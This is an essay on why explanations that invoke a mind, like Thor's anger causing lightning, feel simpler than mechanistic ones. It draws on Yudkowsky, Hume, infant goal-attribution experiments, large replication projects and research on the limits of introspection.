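# Why a conscious mind seems a simple explanation: agency as a built-in concept, and where the intuition fails

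## The argument that minds only seem simple

Many people find an explanation that names a mind simpler than one that names a mechanism. "Someone did it" seems to assume less than a chain of physical causes does, although the minds people know best run on human brains, which are among the most complicated things known. Philosophers and psychologists have asked why such explanations seem simpler and whether that is a reason to believe them. One answer to the first question is that humans have the concept of an agent from early in life and cannot see the workings of their own minds, so they can understand an explanation by a mind without learning anything new or noticing how much it assumes.

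Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning, made this argument in the essay *Occam's Razor*, named after the rule that the simpler of two explanations is better, other things being equal. In the essay's example, Norse villagers see lightning strike and suppose that a powerful agent, Thor, threw it in anger. A physicist would instead start from Maxwell's equations, which describe how electric charges, currents and fields affect one another. The villagers' explanation seems far shorter to them because "Thor was angry" takes three words and everyone already knows what anger is. To follow the physicist's explanation, they would first have to learn calculus, and before that, mathematical notation and the idea of mathematics itself.

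Yudkowsky then replaces the villager with a computer, which has no human concepts or experience of anger to draw on. A short program can simulate Maxwell's equations. A program for Thor would have to simulate an intelligent, emotional mind, including whatever lets Thor notice an insult, resent it, pick a target and take aim. Maxwell's equations are therefore the simpler explanation for the computer, although Thor seemed simpler to the villager.

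Maxwell's equations do not predict a particular lightning strike unless one also knows the state of the cloud and the air. Thor's anger does not predict the strike either. Yudkowsky makes this point with a joke from the novelist Robert Heinlein, that the simplest explanation of anything is that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it. If the event is the sequence 0101010101, someone who blames the witch still has to spell out the whole sequence to say what she did. The explanation sounds short because "it" stands in for the sequence and "witch" stands in for a complex mind that has not been described.

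### Agents, minds and mechanisms

Thor is an agent, has a mind and is presumably conscious, and stories about him don't separate these properties. An agent acts towards goals but need not be conscious. A chess program, for example, acts towards checkmate. A mind, as used here, is a system that takes in information, keeps some of it and uses it to choose what to do. A nematode worm, with a few hundred neurons, has a very small mind. Scott Alexander, in a post on Astral Codex Ten, puts the file needed to simulate it at a few hundred kilobytes. A conscious mind is one that has experiences, such as the pain of a toothache. Nobody knows whether a nematode has any. A mechanism, such as a pendulum clock, is an arrangement of mindless parts that produces an outcome by regular steps.

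The categories of agent and mechanism overlap. If no single neuron has a mind, then a brain is a mechanism, and a living person is an agent whose conscious mind runs on one. So explaining something by a mind need not rule out explaining it by a mechanism. "The neighbour was angry and slammed the door" can be true, and a neuroscientist could still explain the anger by what happened in the neighbour's brain. The argument depends on whether someone treats the mind as needing no further explanation.

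Intuitively, though, the two do seem to compete. Toni Adleberg argues in the philosophy thesis *The Thought Experiments Are Rigged* that people who understand a system as a mechanism are unlikely to understand it as an agent. Adleberg combines this with a model by Arico, Fiala, Goldberg and Nichols (2011), in which people must see a system as an agent before it strikes them as conscious. If both are right, a mechanical description would make a system seem less conscious, whether or not it is.

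The difference between a mind and a conscious mind matters because a story like Thor's explains events mostly through abilities that need not be conscious, such as the perception, memory and planning it takes to throw a bolt at an enemy. Alexander draws this distinction in *Why I'm Staying Out Of The Substack Religion Debate*, the post that began the exchange. He argues that consciousness may be mysterious but computation is not, and that brain damage, drugs and genes all alter the computation in ways that tie it to ordinary matter. In *Complex Minds*, the philosopher Colin McGinn also holds that most of the mind is unconscious. His main example is language, because speakers put words in order without being aware of how they do it.

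### Four things "simple" can mean

An explanation can be simple in the sense that it is short to say. The witch explanation is simpler than its rivals in this sense, but Yudkowsky shows how little that is worth by abbreviating Heinlein's whole sentence to a made-up word, "Fnord". The explanation is now one word long but no simpler, since a listener must first learn what "Fnord" stands for. Familiar words work the same way, except that the listener learned them long ago. Alexander's example is "Taj Mahal". A lesser building might need a longer description, "like the Taj Mahal, but smaller, and with fewer minarets", which makes it sound more complicated. Without the name, an architect would have to specify every brick of both buildings.

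An explanation can also be simple because it involves few causes. One of Newton's rules of method in the *Principia* (1687) is to admit no more causes of natural things than are true and sufficient to explain them. But counting causes can favour strange theories. Alexander imagines a society that seriously debates whether aliens helped Napoleon to power, and says the alien theory needs only one alien, while the usual history needs thousands of Frenchmen.

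Counting kinds of thing can give a different result from counting things. In the *Notes to Simplicity* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Baker supposes that animals have damaged a lawn. Twelve rabbits could have done it, or one deer and three rabbits. The first explanation has more animals and the second has more kinds of animal. In the main entry, *Simplicity*, Baker reports that philosophers usually read Occam's razor as a rule about kinds, and warns that the count depends on how one divides the world up. So a villager who classes Thor as a person can count him as a simple explanation, because he adds no new kind of thing to the world, only one more person with unusual strength.

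Finally, an explanation can be simple because the shortest computer program that produces the thing described takes few bits. The number of bits is its description length, which depends on the programming language used, called the reference language. This sense is close to what Baker calls elegance, which concerns how few and how concise a theory's basic principles are. Elegance often conflicts with postulating few things. For example, astronomers once postulated an unseen planet, Neptune, to account for disturbances in the orbits of the known planets. They added an object to the solar system and kept the laws of motion as they were.

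The Thor story takes fewer words than the physics and has fewer causes, with one god instead of an enormous number of charged particles. Whether it has fewer kinds of things depends on how they are sorted. It is clearly more complex than the physics only when measured in bits. So someone who says the Thor story is simpler is right in at least two senses, and the dispute is over whether simplicity in those senses has anything to do with truth.

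All four differ from felt simplicity, which is how simple an explanation seems to the person judging it. Baker quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré: "everyone calls simple what he finds easy to understand, according to his habits."

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. "Agent" is a concept that people have early and without instruction.
2. The workings of a mind are hidden from its owner.
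3. People judge an explanation simple by how little it adds to the concepts they already have.
4. Measured in a language not fitted to humans, a mind takes long to specify.

Therefore the felt simplicity of a mind is no reason to think that a mind is the true cause.

Yudkowsky means the first premise when he says that humans have a built-in vocabulary for anger and none for calculus. A stronger version would make "agent" a conceptual primitive, a concept that people do not build from simpler ones. The argument does not depend on the stronger version. Even if infants built the concept from simpler ones in their first year, adults would still be able to use it readily and would still have to learn calculus at school.

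The second premise explains why having the concept does not reveal its complexity. Yudkowsky writes that anger seems simple because nobody sees the neural circuitry that produces it. McGinn compares the mind with the body. People had no idea how much lay under the skin until they dissected animals, and because nobody can open up a mind in the same way, they have been slower to learn how much it contains. McGinn offers this as the likelier hypothesis and does not claim to have proved it. McGinn also says that the figure of 90 per cent for the unconscious share of the mind is a wild guess.

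McGinn adds the qualification that most people would agree a mind is more complicated than a leaf or a grain of sand. The argument therefore has to account for why they still find an explanation that uses a mind simple, and the third premise is there to do this. On that premise, people judge an explanation's simplicity only by what it adds to the concepts they already have. Someone who already has the concept of an angry person needs no new concept for an angry person in the sky. This is the most directly psychological of the four premises, and it could easily be false, since people might instead judge simplicity by counting causes, whatever concepts they have.

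If the first three premises hold, felt simplicity tells its owner very little about the cause of the event. Write F for the fact that the mind-based explanation feels simple, M for the hypothesis that a mind caused the event, and N for the hypothesis that a mindless mechanism did. By Bayes' rule, learning F multiplies the odds of M against N by the ratio

P(F | M) / P(F | N).

The villager would find "Thor was angry" simple whether or not Thor existed, because the feeling of simplicity comes from the villager's own concepts and ignorance of how anger works. The feeling is about equally probable in either case, so the likelihood ratio is about one and the odds that Thor exists don't change.

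The defender of Thor can still reply that a simpler hypothesis deserves better starting odds, since Occam's razor concerns the odds one assigns before looking at the evidence. The fourth premise answers this with a measure of simplicity that does not rely on human concepts, and by that measure minds are complex. This premise also draws the most philosophical resistance. Matthew Adelstein, a theist whom Alexander answers, holds that minds are fundamental and do not reduce to anything else, so a mind without limits is very simple. In Alexander's programming analogy, the language of reality would then come with a ready-made library, and one could specify a mind just by writing "import Mind". Alexander replies that brains show no sign of using such a library, since they build minds up neuron by neuron. The argument therefore depends heavily on the phrase "not fitted to humans" in the fourth premise,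 and a critic may fairly ask which languages qualify.

### Locke, Hume and "mind first"

The older tradition treated the intuition as a proof. In the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke argued that something must always have existed, since nothing comes from nothing, and that this something must think. He held that matter by itself could not produce motion, and that even if it had always been moving, it could produce only changes of shape and size, never thought. He found it as inconceivable that unthinking matter could produce a thinking being as that matter could come from nothing, and he appealed to "everyone's own thoughts" for support.

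The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who quotes the passage at length in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), calls the picture behind it the "Mind-first" view, in which an intelligent God is the source of all design and the last answer to any chain of "why" questions. Dennett objects that Locke mistook a limit of imagination for a limit on what matter can do. Darwin later described natural selection, a mindless process that produces design and eventually minds. *Evolution as Algorithm*, a short paper Dennett published the same year as the book, quotes a reviewer from the 1860s who saw this and was appalled, protesting that the theory put absolute ignorance in the place of absolute wisdom. Darwin's theory undermines Locke's claim that no alternative is possible, but it doesn't explain why the claim seemed so obvious.

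David Hume had already taken up that question in the *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779). The sceptic Philo grants that ideas in a human mind arrange themselves into the plan of a watch or a house, but says that they do so by an "unknown, inexplicable economy". Explaining the world's order by a mind therefore leaves the mind's own order to be explained. Philo asks why, if we are going to stop at a mind, we should not stop at the material world instead. His argument comes close to the second premise.

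Hume described the psychology in an earlier book, *The Natural History of Religion* (1757). He writes that people's lives depend on causes they cannot see. If they could take nature apart, they would find only the structure of small parts, working by "a regular and constant machinery". Most cannot, so they fall back on what they know best. Hume describes a "universal tendency among mankind to conceive all beings like themselves", and to give every object the qualities "of which they are intimately conscious". They see faces in the moon and armies in the clouds, and read malice or goodwill into whatever hurts or pleases them. Hume notes that even philosophers had ascribed sympathies and antipathies to lifeless matter.

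Hume and Yudkowsky differ on what triggers the tendency. For Hume, it is hope and, above all, fear, which is why gamblers and sailors are so superstitious. Yudkowsky's villager need not be afraid, but only lack the vocabulary to describe physics. Some later psychologists kept the link with danger and proposed an evolved device, HADD, that errs towards seeing agents, but the four premises do not depend on this proposal.

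Hume also saw the limits of this kind of explanation. *The Natural History of Religion* opens by separating the question of religion's foundation in reason from the question of its origin in human nature. Hume professes to find the first easy, declaring that the whole frame of nature points to an intelligent author, and spends the book on the second. Whether or not he was sincere, he was right to separate the two. Inferring that a belief is false from how people came to hold it is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

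The four-premise argument can be misused in the same way. It explains an intuition but does not by itself show that any particular explanation by a mind is false. Someone who comes home to a forced lock and missing silver will think of a burglar at once, and the thought will feel simple for the reasons given in the first three premises. The thought is also very probably correct, but there are better grounds for believing it than that feeling, because burglars exist, want silver, and force locks.

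## Whether "agent" is a concept people are born with

The first premise is that people have the concept of an agent early and without instruction. Developmental psychologists have tested claims like this mostly by watching where babies look. Some, including Susan Carey, Elizabeth Spelke and Alan Leslie, hold that the ability to recognise agents is innate, much like the ability to recognise solid objects. On this nativist view, experience teaches a child which things are agents and what they want, but not what an agent is. On the learning account, infants learn the concept itself from experience, including the experience of reaching for things.

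If "agent" were a conceptual primitive, babies would use it early and nobody would need to teach it to them. People would apply it automatically, and it would be hard to define in simpler terms. These signs are not proof. Babies can learn a lot in a few months, so a concept that appears early may still be learned. Adults do many things automatically that they once had to learn, such as reading road signs. The last sign is the hardest to test, because researchers can tell from looking times that a baby distinguishes two events, but not which concepts the baby uses to do it.

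### Shapes that fight and chase

The best-known evidence for automatic use of the concept "agent" comes from a silent film about two and a half minutes long. Heider and Simmel made it for *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944) by photographing cardboard shapes one frame at a time. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. Three groups of undergraduate women each watched the film twice.

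The 34 women in the first group were asked only to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, a man has arranged to meet a woman, who turns up with another man. The men fight, and the first man corners the woman in a room. She escapes with the second man, and the first smashes the walls in a rage. The one woman who described the shapes in geometric terms still called the large triangle "he" near the end.

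Heider and Simmel told the 36 women in the second group to treat the movements as the actions of persons, then asked them questions. Their answers agreed closely. Thirty-five used words like "aggressive", "mean" or "bully" for the large triangle, and 33 said that the disc went into the house out of fear or for shelter. The 44 women in the third group had the same instruction but saw the film backwards, and all but two described human actions. Because both groups had been told to see persons, only the first group's answers show what people do unprompted.

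Heider and Simmel wanted to know which features of the movement produced these impressions. Although shape and door moved together and in contact, every viewer saw the shape push or pull the door rather than the reverse. Heider and Simmel attribute this to the rest of the film, in which the shapes often move by themselves and the door never does. They argue that viewers would have seen the door push the triangle if the door had moved about alone and the triangle had not. The timing of the movements also affects what viewers see. When the large triangle moves up to the small one and stops, and the small one then starts moving in the same direction, viewers see the large triangle hit the small one. When the film runs backwards, they see the small triangle hit the large one.

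Later researchers reduced the displays to one or two shapes. Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism* describes two clips that differ only slightly. In one, a red circle hits a green circle, which then moves off like a billiard ball. In the other, the green circle moves off just before the red one arrives, so the green circle seems to be running away and the red one seems to want to catch it. In a 2000 review of such work, Brian Scholl and Patrice Tremoulet discuss even simpler displays, in which a single dot can look alive if it abruptly changes speed and direction with nothing nearby to push it.

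Many authors cite the 1944 film as evidence that people see minds where there are none. Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, object that Heider and Simmel built the film to look like agents at work. Hardly anything moves like those shapes except living things and things people have made to imitate them. If an experimenter alters or removes the cues, viewers stop seeing agents and can hardly make sense of the event. Willard and Russell-Wilks add that the women who watched the film were describing the scene they thought the experimenters meant to portray, and did not believe the triangles were alive, so the mind they detected was the experimenter's. Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024), in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, make the same point about the film's design.

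Some of the 1944 answers support this objection. One woman wrote a mock melodrama with a hero, a villain and a "sweet circle", and apologised for not having caught the exact conversation. She plainly knew that she was playing a game. The objection also applies to newer films. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* reports showing 32 new coloured films to 66 people, but those films were also designed to depict social plots.

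The objection works against anyone who uses the film to show that people see too many agents, as the theory of HADD holds. It is much weaker against the first premise, which requires only that the concept be readily available. When 33 out of 34 people describe bits of cardboard as characters without being asked to, they evidently find that easier than describing the geometry. Heider and Simmel themselves used words like "fight" and "chase" in their list of scenes because, they explained, a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated. But their viewers were adults, who had had some twenty years to learn about agents. Psychologists had to test infants to find out whether that learning was necessary.

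### What infants expect of an agent

Infants can't describe what they see, but they look longer at things that are new or unexpected. The psychologist Amanda Woodward used this in an experiment published in 1998. A baby watches a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys, say a bear rather than a ball, until the baby loses interest. The experimenter then swaps the toys' positions. On some trials the hand reaches to the same place as before and takes the ball, and on others it reaches to the other place and takes the bear.

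Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand took a different toy than when it moved along a different path. They apparently paid more attention to the goal of the movement than to its path. Infants did not respond this way when an inanimate object touched the toys instead. Infants of five or six months also showed the effect with a hand. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) list versions of the experiment in which the agent picks the toy up or moves its whole body towards it.

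Infants respond differently to unfamiliar events depending on whether they have cues that the thing involved is animate or that its action has a goal. In a later review, Woodward therefore rejects explanations such as the idea that a hand draws a baby's eye to whatever it touches, making a new toy seem newer. Contact with a toy would not by itself produce that difference in response.

In 1995, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and two colleagues showed twelve-month-olds an animation in which a small circle jumps over a barrier to reach a large circle. After the infants had seen this many times, the barrier disappeared, and the small circle either jumped as before or went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though only the straight path was new to them. Another group had first watched the circle make the same jump when the barrier was not in its way. In the later test,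 these infants did not look longer at the jump than at the straight path.

The obvious reading is that infants expect an agent to take an efficient route to its goal. Gergely and Csibra later developed this into an account of how infants read goals, which they call the teleological stance. On this account, the infant assumes that an action is an efficient way to bring about an outcome, given the physical constraints of the situation. The infant can then use any two of the action, the outcome and the constraints to infer the third. For example, if a circle jumps on its way to another circle, the infant can infer that something is probably in the way, even if a screen hides it.

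On this account, infants consider only where the circle is going and what stands in its way. They need not think that it wants anything or believes there is a barrier. Their concept of an agent would therefore apply to a homing missile as well as to a person. It requires much less than the concept used in the intentional stance, in which one predicts what a thing will do by attributing beliefs and desires to it.

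The account also makes it less clear that "agent" is a primitive concept. If an agent is just something that takes efficient routes to outcomes, we can define it in terms of motion, obstacles and outcomes, which seem to be simpler ideas. A nativist could reply that this definition is too broad. A ball rolling down a valley also takes a short route to a resting place, but nobody thinks it has a goal, and it isn't obvious how the definition could exclude the ball without using the idea of a goal. Looking times are unlikely to settle this, but the first premise does not depend on the answer.

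### The case for learning

Three-month-olds do not show the effect Woodward found. They look about equally long whether the hand takes a different toy or takes the same toy from a different place. Infants start to expect people to reach for a particular object between three and five months, at about the same time they become able to reach for and pick up objects without help. This suggests that infants may learn that other people's reaches have goals by having goals of their own. Jessica Sommerville, Woodward and Amy Needham supported this idea in 2005 by giving three-month-olds Velcro mittens that let them pick up toys. After playing with the mittens, the infants did respond when the hand's goal changed to a different toy.

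Woo and colleagues (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, offer a different explanation. A reach could be aimed at an object or at a place, and a three-month-old may not know which is more likely. Infants of this age who had never successfully reached for anything themselves came to expect a person to go for an object after seeing that person reach for it wherever it was, and to go for a place after seeing the person reach there whatever was in it.

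If this is right, infants have to learn what people usually reach for, but they do not need practice at reaching to see that a reach has a goal. That favours the nativists, though not conclusively, because a three-month-old has already spent many waking hours watching people pick things up and may have learned about goals that way.

Experience also shapes how children extend what they know about people to other things. Carey found in the 1980s that young children in American cities use humans as their model when reasoning about animals. If they learn that people have some unfamiliar thing inside them, they conclude that dogs have it too, but they are less willing to reason from dogs to people. Patricia Herrmann, Sandra Waxman and Douglas Medin tested in 2010 whether children start out this way. Five-year-olds in a city reasoned as Carey had described, but three-year-olds did not favour humans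 as the model. The researchers concluded that children acquire the human-centred pattern between three and five, perhaps from stories and films in which animals talk and wear clothes.

These children answered questions about bodies, so the result is not direct evidence of whether they have the concept of an agent. It does count against Hume's "universal tendency" to conceive all beings like ourselves, if he meant that people have it from the start. A villager might have the concept of an agent from infancy and still have to learn from other villagers to apply it to the sky.

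Concepts of mind also vary between cultures. In a study published in 2021, Kara Weisman and colleagues asked adults and children in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu whether various beings could, for instance, get hungry, remember things or feel love. In all five countries, people's answers separated thinking from bodily sensation. They differed over emotions, which would include Thor's anger. Some groups placed emotions with the body, some with the mind and some in a category of their own.

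### What the large replications found

Most experiments on infants are small, because babies are hard to recruit and often cry or fall asleep. The ManyBabies consortium tries to overcome this by having dozens of laboratories run the same experiment. Two of its projects have tested claims that infants understand much more about agents than what their goals are.

J. Kiley Hamlin and colleagues tested whether infants judge agents by how they treat others. They reported in 2007 that infants who had watched a character struggle to climb a hill preferred another character who helped it up to one who pushed it back down. Other laboratories got mixed results when they tried to repeat this. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* reports a study in which 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants and kept the data from 567 of them, aged between five and a half and ten and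 a half months. About 49 per cent of those 567 preferred the helper, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

This result weakens the case for a rich built-in concept of agents as having good or ill will, which is the concept people use when they explain a storm by a god's malice. The evidence on goals is largely unaffected, because an infant could see that the climber was trying to get up the hill without having any opinion of the character in its way.

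The other project concerned what agents know. Psychologists once largely agreed that children understand other people's beliefs only from about the age of four, when they can say where someone with a false belief will look for a hidden object. From 2005, several research teams reported signs of this understanding in the second year of life, and a few in the first. Their evidence included anticipatory looking, in which a child looks towards the place where an agent is about to appear.

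Attempts to repeat this work often failed. In 2018, Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy reviewed 65 published and unpublished studies and found that failures and partial successes together outnumbered full successes. In some of the failed experiments, participants did not anticipate an agent's action even when they only had to consider its goal, so researchers could not tell whether participants had failed to follow what the agent believed or had not engaged with the film at all.

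In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) therefore started with an easier test than one of false belief. They asked whether people anticipate an agent's action differently depending on whether the agent knows where something is. The team included researchers who had reported the original effects and others who had failed to replicate them. They analysed data from 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, and 703 adults.

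Participants watched a bear chase another character through a forked tunnel with a box at each exit. In the warm-up films, the other character hid in one of the boxes and the bear came out at the exit beside it. In the test films, the character got into one box and then moved to the other. In one version the bear saw where the character ended up, and in the other it was behind a door and came back only once the character had hidden. The bear then entered the tunnel and the picture froze for four seconds, while an eye-tracker or a webcam recorded where the viewer looked. A viewer who keeps track of what the bear knows should look more at the correct exit when the bear has seen the hiding place than when it hasn't.

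Both age groups had anticipated the bear's path in the warm-up films. In an earlier pilot, about 68 per cent of toddlers' first looks went to the correct exit. Zimmer's dissertation, *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (2025), includes the full study and also reports a webcam experiment in which 125 toddlers anticipated actions based on goals.

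The adults also took account of what the bear knew. The share of their looking that went to the correct exit was about 20 percentage points higher when the bear had seen the hiding place. For the toddlers, the share was about 10 points lower when the bear had seen it. The data on this measure were 21 times as probable under a model with a difference between the two conditions as under one without (a Bayes factor of 21). For first looks, the Bayes factor was only 2.4, too low for the team to count as substantial evidence.

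Nobody had predicted that toddlers would do the reverse of what adults do, and Schuwerk and colleagues leave open whether toddlers lack the ability or the task failed to bring it out. One reason to suspect the task is that the toddlers got worse at anticipating the bear over the four warm-up films, while the adults got better, so the toddlers may have been losing interest by the time of the test. Toddlers might also have tracked the bear's ignorance without knowing what to expect from an ignorant bear, but that would not explain why they looked more at the correct exit when the bear was ignorant.

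In this large experiment, toddlers did not show in the expected way that they could tell whether a person had seen the relevant event. A child who understands that someone has a false belief should be able to tell this. The experiment did not test false belief itself, so it doesn't refute the claim that toddlers understand it. But together with the failed replications, it makes the early evidence on beliefs much less secure than the evidence on goals.

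### From goals to a conscious mind

An agent need not be conscious, so an infant who expects a circle to take a short route does not necessarily credit it with experiences. Woo, Chisholm and Spelke (2024), in *Do toddlers reason about other people's experiences of objects?*, come closer to testing whether young children attribute experiences to others. In their experiments, an actor reached for pictures that looked different from the actor's side, such as a drawing that resembles a duck one way up and a rabbit the other. Toddlers took account of whether the actor could see a picture, but not of what it looked like to the actor.

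Even this does not test whether toddlers think there is something it is like to be the actor. A toddler might understand that other people have experiences without being able to work out what someone across a table is experiencing. Looking times show whether a child predicts an action correctly, and a child could do that without any idea of consciousness.

Children acquire a fuller concept of mind over the next few years. Zimmer reports that 27-month-olds already prefer a speaker who says "know" to one who says "think". Children usually begin to reason aloud about false beliefs at around four. They don't take lessons in this, but by then they have heard a lot of talk about what people want, know and feel.

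There is good evidence that people can recognise goals within the first year of life, perhaps without having to learn what a goal is. There is no comparable evidence that they are born with the concept of a conscious mind. Yudkowsky's argument can still hold, because the villager who blames Thor is an adult who learned long ago what anger is. But the infant experiments explain only part of why the villager finds Thor a simple explanation. They may explain why "Thor threw it" is easy to understand, since throwing a bolt at an enemy is an action with a goal. "Thor was angry" ascribes a feeling, and probably seems simple for other reasons, such as years of talking about anger and the villager's own experience of it.

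## Why a mind seems simple to its owner

A villager who blames the storm on Thor's anger knows from experience what anger feels like, what tends to set it off and what it makes him want to do. But he doesn't know how his brain interpreted a neighbour's remark as an insult, or how the insult led to a hot face and clenched fists. According to the second premise, everyone has this same partial knowledge of nearly everything their mind does.

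### Results without the process

Several psychologists have argued that introspection, or attending to one's own thoughts and feelings, shows people only the results of their mental processes, even though it seems to show how their minds work. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, repeat an example from George Miller. People asked for their mother's maiden name think of it at once, but when asked how they found it, most can say only that it just came to them. Similarly, a woman can recognise her aunt across the street at a glance but cannot say how she told that face from the hundreds of others she knows. Some people lose this ability after a brain injury but still see eyes, noses and mouths clearly, so recognising a face must take some further work that healthy people never notice.

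Nisbett and Wilson studied whether people know what causes their choices and judgements, which they explain fluently when asked. In one study, 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

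They also discuss a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Most people missed the hardest solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum, until Maier casually set a cord swinging. They then typically found it within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen a different, useless hint, and all of these people said that it had helped and the real one had not.

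Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their own behaviour using common ideas about what causes what. They gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had made the passage more moving. Students whose version lacked the description guessed that it would have had a very similar effect.

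Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that the shoppers may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish. They also admit that the results don't rule out people observing their own thinking in some conditions, such as after training or when interrupted partway through. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon later defended the reports people give while thinking aloud, arguing that people can accurately report what they are attending to at the time.

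This is compatible with the second premise, because the things people attend to are results of earlier processing. An acquaintance of Nisbett and Wilson insisted he knew exactly how he had recalled his mother's maiden name. He had first thought of his uncle's last name, which was the same. He could not say how he had recalled his uncle's name, but he felt he had described the process. People know a great deal about their own sensations, plans and memories that nobody else knows, and Nisbett and Wilson suggest that this makes it easy to believe they can also observe the processes behind them. *Self-Knowledge*, a later review, distinguishes this ignorance from repression, in which people keep unwelcome thoughts out of mind. People who repressed nothing would still be unable to observe how their memory works.

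Engineers who try to build a mind have to supply the missing steps. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky describes how he, Seymour Papert and their students took several years to make a robot that could stack children's blocks. The robot needed programs to find the edges of blocks in a camera image, recognise its own hand, steer the hand around obstacles and check each block's apparent position by touch. It also had to avoid taking blocks out of the tower it was building, which people regard as common sense. Minsky found that many everyday problems were more complicated than the puzzles and games adults consider hard, and concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best."

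McGinn expects the whole mind to be like this. Minds, like bodies, evolved over millions of years, and an animal can benefit from its mind without being able to inspect it. McGinn thinks even pain, which can feel like a single thing that is either on or off, is a finely adjusted system. Minsky's experience supports McGinn's claim that minds contain far more than they seem to. It does not show that ignorance makes them seem simple, as McGinn also claims, because people assume that many other things they are ignorant of are complicated.

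### Predicting other people by imagining their situation

In the 1980s, the philosophers Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman argued that people can often predict what others will do without a theory of minds, because each person can use their own mind as a model. On this view, called the simulation account of mentalizing, ignorance of how minds work is often not a serious handicap in predicting others.

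Goldman illustrates it with a question from a 1982 study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Two travellers get stuck in the same traffic jam and reach the airport half an hour after their flights were due to leave. One learns that his flight left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Asked who would be more upset, nearly everyone chose the second man.

On the simulation account, people reach this answer in four steps.

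1. They imagine being in each traveller's place, with his wish to catch the plane and his belief about when it left.
2. They let their own emotional responses run on these imagined facts, as they would on real ones, but without acting on the outcome.
3. They notice that the five-minute miss produces more annoyance.
4. They attribute that annoyance to the second traveller.

They never need to know why a near miss is more annoying. Engineers can likewise learn how a wing behaves by testing a model in a wind tunnel, without solving the equations for airflow.

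The villager can treat Thor in the same way. He imagines being strong, proud and insulted, and finds that he would want to throw something. "Thor was angry" needs only three words because the villager's brain supplies the rest of the explanation. In effect, he is measuring simplicity in a reference language that has a human brain built in.

Other philosophers and psychologists think that people do have a theory of minds, though they may be unable to state it. The theory might include the rule that people do what they believe will get them what they want. One way to test the two accounts is to look at people's mistakes. If people use their own minds as models, their current state should distort their predictions about others. Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein found this distortion in 2003 when they asked people at a gym whether hunger or thirst would bother hikers more if they were lost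 without food or water. People who had just exercised chose thirst more often than people who had not yet started.

People also make mistakes that simulation ought to prevent. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present. Nisbett and Wilson report that people who heard a detailed description of these experiments all predicted that the presence of others would make no difference to them or to anyone else. If they had used their own minds to simulate the situation, they should have felt the same reluctance as the real bystanders. Defenders of simulation reply that people who only hear about a room full of silent strangers may fail to imagine whatever holds real bystanders back.

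Many researchers now think that people understand other minds partly by simulating them and partly by using a theory. Which method they use makes little difference to the second premise. Someone can simulate Thor without describing a mind at all, and someone who uses a theory needs only a few general terms, such as "wants" and "believes", which do not describe how a mind forms a belief or weighs one desire against another.

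### How hard people think psychology is

If minds seem simple because their workings are hidden, people should underestimate how hard it is to explain what minds do. Frank Keil, Kristi Lockhart and Esther Schlegel tested this in a study published in 2010, which the blog post *Unraveling the "obviousness" bias in psychology* (2011) summarises. They collected questions from physics, chemistry, biology, psychology and economics, and used ratings from adults to make the sets equally difficult. The questions included why eggs turn solid when they cook and why it is hard to understand two people talking at once. People from kindergarten age to adulthood then rated each question from 1 (very easy to understand) to 5 (very hard).

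Children from second to eighth grade, roughly seven to fourteen years old, thought the psychology questions were much easier than the others. Kindergartners and adults rated all the sciences about equally hard. The adults' ratings are not surprising, since the researchers had used adults to match the questions for difficulty. But when asked how easy it would be to work out the answers just by living and watching things, adults also rated psychology as easier than the natural sciences.

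Within psychology, children also thought questions from neuroscience and cognitive psychology were harder than questions about personality and social life. Explaining an event as the act of an angry god belongs with the second group, because it concerns the god's character and how others have treated him.

These results only partly fit the second premise. Adults may be partly right that they learn more psychology than chemistry from living among people, but they don't learn from daily life why two voices are hard to follow at once. The kindergartners' answers are harder to reconcile with the premise. A five-year-old's mind is as opaque to its owner as a ten-year-old's, so if opacity were enough to make minds seem easy to explain, the youngest children should have shown the bias too, unless they were too young to use the scale properly. Perhaps children first have to learn that eggs and electricity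 involve hidden parts and special vocabulary before psychology seems easy by comparison.

People also overestimate how well they understand things other than minds. Leonid Rozenblit and Keil showed this in 2002 and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as a zip, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock, then to write out step by step how each one worked, and then to rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. Summarising this work in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) writes that people may get only one or two components right even for a lock or a bicycle, and that they often discover the gaps only when they try to explain.

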